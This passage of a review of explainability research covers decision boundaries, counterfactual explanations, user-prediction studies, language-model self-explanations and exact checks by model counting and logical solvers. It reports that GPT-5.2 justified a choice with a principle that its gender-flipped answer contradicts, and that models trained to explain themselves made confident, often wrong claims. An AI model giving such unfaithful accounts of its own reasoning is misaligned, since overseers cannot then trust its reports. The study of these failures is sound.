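Testing one edit at a time can also miss features that work together. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2020), in *Auditing and Debugging Deep Learning Models via Decision Boundaries*, illustrate this with a model that recommends against bail for an unemployed 40-year-old man with two prior arrests. Removing one arrest wouldn't change the recommendation, and raising his age alone wouldn't change it until he was 54. But the recommendation would change if he were 45 and had one prior arrest. Testing pairs of edits would catch this, though 20 features give 190 pairs to test. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary also suggest making a copy of each person that differs only in gender and, when both get the same label, comparing their distances from the boundary.

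The choice of prior also affects explanations of real classifiers. *Constraint-Driven Explanations for Black Box ML Models* (Shrotri, Narodytska and colleagues, 2022) explains the same prediction about a bank's client twice, using a method similar to LIME. In the bank's data, a client with no previous contacts always has an undefined time since the last contact and an unknown outcome. The first explanation used random changes to the client's record, which break this rule. The second used only records that obeyed this and a few similar rules, and the number of previous contacts and their outcome dropped out of the five most important features.

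### Whether people can predict the classifier

An accurate explanation may not help the person reading it. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations helped 32 students predict a classifier's output. One classifier, with 81% test accuracy, labelled excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative. Another, with 83% test accuracy, predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

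One of the five explanations in the study shows a series of edits that take an input across the decision boundary. The method samples edited versions of the input and picks one that has the other label and as few edits as possible. It then makes those edits one at a time, each time choosing the one that changes the difference between the two class scores least, so the edits with the largest effect tend to come last. The students saw up to four steps, with the difference in scores after each.

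Two of the other methods were LIME and Anchor. Anchor gives a rule, and inputs that fit the rule usually get the same prediction. The Prototype method shows the stored example most similar to the input, and the Composite method combines the other four.

Students took one or both of two tests. In the first, they studied 16 inputs with the classifier's predictions and then predicted its outputs on new inputs. They then studied the same 16 inputs with explanations and predicted the outputs on the new inputs again. In the second test, students saw an input and the classifier's prediction, and predicted the output for an edited version, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one. Hase and Bansal included equal numbers of correct and incorrect classifier predictions so that students couldn't succeed by guessing the true label.

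Without explanations, the students were right about 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on incomes. The table shows how many percentage points the explanations added. The first two columns combine both tests, and the last two combine both tasks.

| Explanation | Reviews | Incomes | New inputs | Edited inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary walk | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
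| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of these 20 differences, LIME on incomes and Prototype on edited inputs, were statistically significant at the 5% level. We'd expect one by chance if none of the explanations worked. The study was too small to rule out a useful effect. The margin of error for the boundary walk was 10 to 13 points in every column, so its true effect on reviews could be from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 11.

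One example suggests why the walk may not help much. The classifier labeled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive. The walk ended at a negative version that described a "sappy" film, "simple in link but unique with human events". Students then had to predict the label of a version with "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid" in place of three of the original words. The correct answer was negative, but it was hard to tell whether these changes resembled the walk's. Across all the methods, students got only 7 of 13 answers right after seeing the explanations. A walk shows one way to cross the boundary, and the reader has to guess which other edits would have the same effect. Comparing many boundary pairs might make that easier, but Hase and Bansal didn't test it.

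They also asked the students to rate the explanations from 1 to 7, and found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions. For reviews, each extra point went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. Asking people whether an explanation makes sense is therefore a poor substitute for testing their predictions. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes a similar result for a model that answers questions about pictures, where highlighting parts of the picture didn't help people predict the answers.

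### Language models that explain their own answers

Many later studies ask a language model to explain its own answer in words. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) proposes two measures for such explanations. An explanation is general if a reader can use it to predict the model's answers to many other inputs, and precise if those predictions are right. For example, "The program is positive because it is exactly loop, loop, step, step" is precise but not general, because it applies to only one program.

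People seem to benefit from these explanations. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), both human participants and language models predicted a model's answers to changed questions better with its explanations than without. The explanations made them less likely to assume that the model would repeat its original answer. The size of the benefit depended on how the researchers changed the questions.

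Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They turned records about patients, employees and others into questions with two possible answers, and paired each question with a real record that differed in at most two features. Five other language models predicted the answer to the second question, with and without the explanation of the first answer. To compare results, Mayne and colleagues divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

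gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.1/0.3, or 33%. The 18 models had gains of 11% to 37%, or 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy.

Most of this gain seems to come from reasons that another capable model could also have suggested, so much of it may not reflect self-knowledge. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer, the gain was still 88–95% as large. A model's own explanations did better in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 points of gain.

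About 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. It swerved when the genders were swapped. The two scenarios form a boundary pair, and comparing them is enough to refute the explanation.

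The benefit may not extend to less structured tasks. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) studied unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts. Explanations didn't help other language models predict the behaviour of either model it examined. Training the two models to explain themselves better produced confident, specific claims that were often wrong. These claims helped weak predictors but misled strong ones.

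### Asking a model where its boundary is

We can also ask a language model for a counterfactual directly. This is cheap, but we normally can't tell how close the answer is to the nearest label change. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, solved this by using three tasks small enough to list every input:

| Question | Features | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
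| Does this person earn more than $50,000? | 80 ages, 24 levels of education | 1,920 |
| Does this house cost more than $1.5 million? | 20 sizes, 5 numbers of bedrooms, 4 of bathrooms, 4 of floors | 1,600 |
| Does this patient have heart disease? | 11 ages, 2 sexes, 8 blood pressures, 11 cholesterol levels | 1,936 |

Seven language models each classified every input, so Mayne and colleagues knew exactly where each model's label changed. The labels didn't need to be correct, because the study tested whether each model could predict its own.

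The distance between two inputs is the change in each feature divided by that feature's range, averaged over the four features. Bedrooms range from 1 to 5, so adding one bedroom and changing nothing else gives a distance of (1/4)/4, or 0.0625. A counterfactual is valid if the model gives it the other label in a new conversation. Its excess distance is its distance from the original input minus the distance from the original to the nearest input with the other label. If those distances are 0.35 and 0.05, the excess is 0.30.

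Mayne and colleagues first asked for any counterfactual and then, separately, for the smallest change that would switch the label. The second request explained how to calculate the distance. These are averages over the seven models, with excess distance calculated only for valid counterfactuals:

| Task | Any change: valid | Any change: excess distance | Smallest change: valid | Smallest change: excess distance |
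|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 0.13 | 36% | 0.02 |
| House prices | 96% | 0.36 | 20% | 0.03 |
| Heart disease | 98% | 0.36 | 27% | 0.02 |

When the prompt didn't ask for a small change, the models changed the inputs more than necessary. OpenAI's o3 gave valid answers every time, but its excess distances were 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. When asked to change a house so that it would cost more than $1.5 million, o3 gave the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. Such an answer shows only that o3 predicts high prices for very large houses.

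When asked for the smallest change, the models usually stopped short of the boundary. Only 50%, 40% and 32% of o3's counterfactuals were valid on the three tasks. On average across all models and tasks, the models found a nearest counterfactual 15% of the time, compared with 3% without this request.

The distance measure doesn't explain the failure. Mayne and colleagues tried three others with Llama 3.3 70B, including one based on text embeddings. Every unconstrained counterfactual was valid, but only about 12% of the minimal ones were. They say this test used house prices, but the figures they give for their original measure match Llama's results for income, so it's unclear which task they used. Rewording each request in twenty ways also made little difference.

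Another possible explanation for the failures is that the boundary moves, so a counterfactual might be valid when the model generates it but invalid when the model classifies it later. To check this, Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question in 50 ways and had Llama classify the inputs again, with some randomness in its answers. Its labels were stable except in a narrow strip around the boundary. Of the counterfactuals that had originally failed, 91.4% failed under all 50 wordings.

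Some of the models struggled to compare distances, but the reasoning models didn't. When asked which of four houses was closest to a given one, o3 was right every time and two DeepSeek-R1 models were right at least 98% of the time. Their problem seemed to be that they didn't try to predict their own answers. In 30 of its reasoning traces, the larger DeepSeek model never tried to, and it often referred to the boundary of some external model. Instructing it to predict its own answer for at least five candidates raised validity on house prices only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

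The overshooting answers are more useful than the cautious ones for finding boundary inputs. Bisection needs a second endpoint with a different label from the original, which only a valid counterfactual has. Any two houses in this dataset are at most 29 single steps apart, so bisection would find a boundary pair in at most five more classifications, though the pair might not be the closest one to the original house.

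### Counterfactuals for text and mathematics

When inputs are less restricted, models often fail to produce valid counterfactuals even if they aren't asked for a minimal change. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tested seven models on six datasets. For film reviews, between 42% and 99% of attempts produced a valid counterfactual, depending on the model. For school mathematics problems, the range was 0% to 13%. The mathematics task is harder because the revised problem must lead to one particular number. In one example, Llama was asked to revise a problem with the answer 16 so that the answer became 25. The correct answer to its revised problem was 22, and Llama answered 26.

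These results depend on starting a new conversation for the final check. When the original answer and the request for a counterfactual stayed in the conversation, one Mistral model's validity on the math problems rose from 0% to 86%. The earlier text contains the target number, so the model can repeat it without solving the revised problem.

Larger models seem to be better at producing valid counterfactuals. In Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' results table, the larger model of each family produced them more often in 12 of 18 comparisons and less often in 5, although the paper's text states that smaller models tended to do so more often. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer trend in ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models. The share of counterfactuals that switched the model's label rose by 12 percentage points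 with each doubling in size. The larger models' edits were also more likely to fall on words that human annotators had marked as evidence.

Kalyvas and colleagues also had each model identify the key evidence before editing it. The edits became smaller and overlapped more with the human annotations, but they switched the label less often. An explanation can therefore look more sensible to a person while describing the model less accurately.

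Neither study could measure excess distance, because nobody knows which of all possible texts is the nearest one with a different label. Both studies, like the one that listed every input, tested models from 2024 and early 2025. The newer models in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* explained their answers in words and didn't propose counterfactuals. It is still unknown whether current models can identify their own boundaries better, but repeating the test would take only a few thousand classifications per model.

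### Counting the exceptions to an explanation

When we can list every input, we can check an explanation by counting its exceptions. For the toy classifier, these are four explanations of a positive label, meaning a score above 0.5:

| Explanation | Programs covered | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| The program is "loop loop step step" | 1 | 0 |
| The first two statements are loops | 4 | 0 |
| The first statement is a loop | 8 | 1 |
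| At least two statements are loops | 11 | 0 |

The first explanation has no exceptions but is useless, so we need to count the programs an explanation covers as well as its exceptions. Precision is the share of covered programs that receive the label the explanation predicts. The third explanation's precision is 7/8.

With 100 yes-or-no features there are about 10³⁰ inputs, too many to list. For some networks we can still count the exceptions by writing the network as a logical formula. *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting* (Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues, 2019) does this for binarized neural networks, whose weights and neuron outputs are all 1 or −1. A neuron outputs 1 when enough of its inputs have the right sign, and a logical formula can express this condition exactly. The toy classifier's label depends on the same kind of condition, since it is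 positive when at least two of four statements are loops.

Narodytska and colleagues combine three formulas describing the network, the explanation, and the valid inputs. They then use a model counter, a program that counts the solutions (called "models") of a formula, to estimate how many inputs satisfy all three and how many of those receive the predicted label. Dividing the second number by the first gives the explanation's precision.

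Narodytska and colleagues used this count to check Anchor, one of the methods in Hase and Bansal's study. Anchor estimates the precision of its rules by sampling inputs, and its estimates averaged more than 0.99. For each of three networks, they checked 300 rules and measured the average gap between Anchor's estimate and the precision found by counting. The second column of results includes only inputs that differ from the original in at most half of the features outside the rule.

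| Network predicts | Gap over all inputs | Gap over nearby inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a loan is granted | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Whether a person earns more than $50,000 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Whether a released prisoner reoffends | 0.25 | 0.21 |

For the income network, rules estimated to hold 99% of the time held only about 65% of the time. Part of this gap may come from Anchor sampling from a distribution centred on the original input, while the count weights every combination of features equally, including implausible ones. The gaps are smaller for nearby inputs, which fits this explanation. But they are still large, so a precision estimated from one set of samples may not hold even for inputs fairly close to the original.

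With the settings used, each approximate count is guaranteed only to be within a factor of 1.8 of the true count, with at least 80% probability. That guarantee alone is too weak to establish gaps of this size. Narodytska and colleagues rely on earlier tests in which the typical error was about 4%, and they report similar accuracy in their own preliminary experiments.

### When sampling is enough

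If every combination of features is valid, we can estimate an explanation's precision without a model counter, by drawing random inputs that fit the explanation and checking what fraction get the predicted label. A model counter is more useful when the valid inputs satisfy complicated rules and are hard to sample.

Shrotri and colleagues offer a compromise. Their tool, CLIME, expresses the rules for valid inputs as a formula and uses a logical solver to sample almost uniformly from the inputs that satisfy it. The classifier itself never has to become a formula, so the method works with any classifier. To test whether an explanation agrees with the classifier often enough, CLIME draws

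N = ln(1/δ) / (2ν²)

samples, where ν is the margin of error and δ is the accepted chance of a wrong conclusion. With both at 0.05, N is about 600. The number doesn't depend on how many possible inputs there are.

Sampling can't prove that an explanation has no exceptions, however. If 600 samples contain none, the true rate could still be about 0.5%, which is more than 5 billion exceptions among the 2⁴⁰ programs of 40 statements. These may not matter for understanding a classifier's typical behaviour, but an attacker may need only one to evade a malware detector.

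### Proofs and their size limits

To prove that an explanation has no exceptions, we use a logical solver to search for an input that fits the explanation but receives a different label. If the solver shows that none exists, the explanation is a sufficient condition for the label. For example, no assignment of steps and loops in which the first two statements are loops has a negative toy label.

The difficulty grows quickly with the size of the network. A ReLU neuron either passes on its input or outputs 0, so the solver may have to consider both cases for every neuron. Fifty neurons have 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) combinations, though solvers can usually rule out most of them without trying each one.

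*Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues, 2026) reduces the solver's work by using a pair of inputs on opposite sides of the decision boundary. The method uses an adversarial attack to find an input similar to the one being explained but with a different label. Neurons that are active for only one of the two inputs probably matter for this boundary, so the solver checks both states for them. The method fixes the remaining neurons in their original state and adds the conditions for that state to the explanation. The proof stays correct, but the explanation covers fewer inputs.

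In tests on fully connected networks with 1 to 14 layers and 13 to 3,072 inputs, the approach could explain deep networks that earlier logic-based methods couldn't handle. But the resulting formulas are large and complex, and need further processing before a person can read them. The proofs also assume exact arithmetic. Computers round their results, which could change the label of an input very close to a tie.

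Code classifiers are much larger than this. A vocabulary as large as GPT-2's would need more than 25 million input variables, with one yes-or-no variable for each token at each of CodeBERT's 510 positions. CodeBERT is also a transformer, so it multiplies values computed from the input by each other, and the linear arithmetic in Kolárik and colleagues' encoding can't represent those products exactly. We'd also need a formula that defines which programs are valid. Narodytska and colleagues note that such a formula may not exist even for images.

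An exact check is still possible if we make the claim narrower. We can take one function and choose ten independent edits, such as renaming a variable, adding a comment or inserting a bounds check. Including or omitting each edit gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions, fewer than the inputs in any of the three tasks that Mayne and colleagues listed in full. We can compile every version, classify the ones that work, and find every boundary pair among them. We can then test the hypothesis that only the bounds check affects the label by counting its exceptions exactly, however large the network is. The result applies only to these versions of this function, so we'd repeat the count on other functions before making a broader claim.
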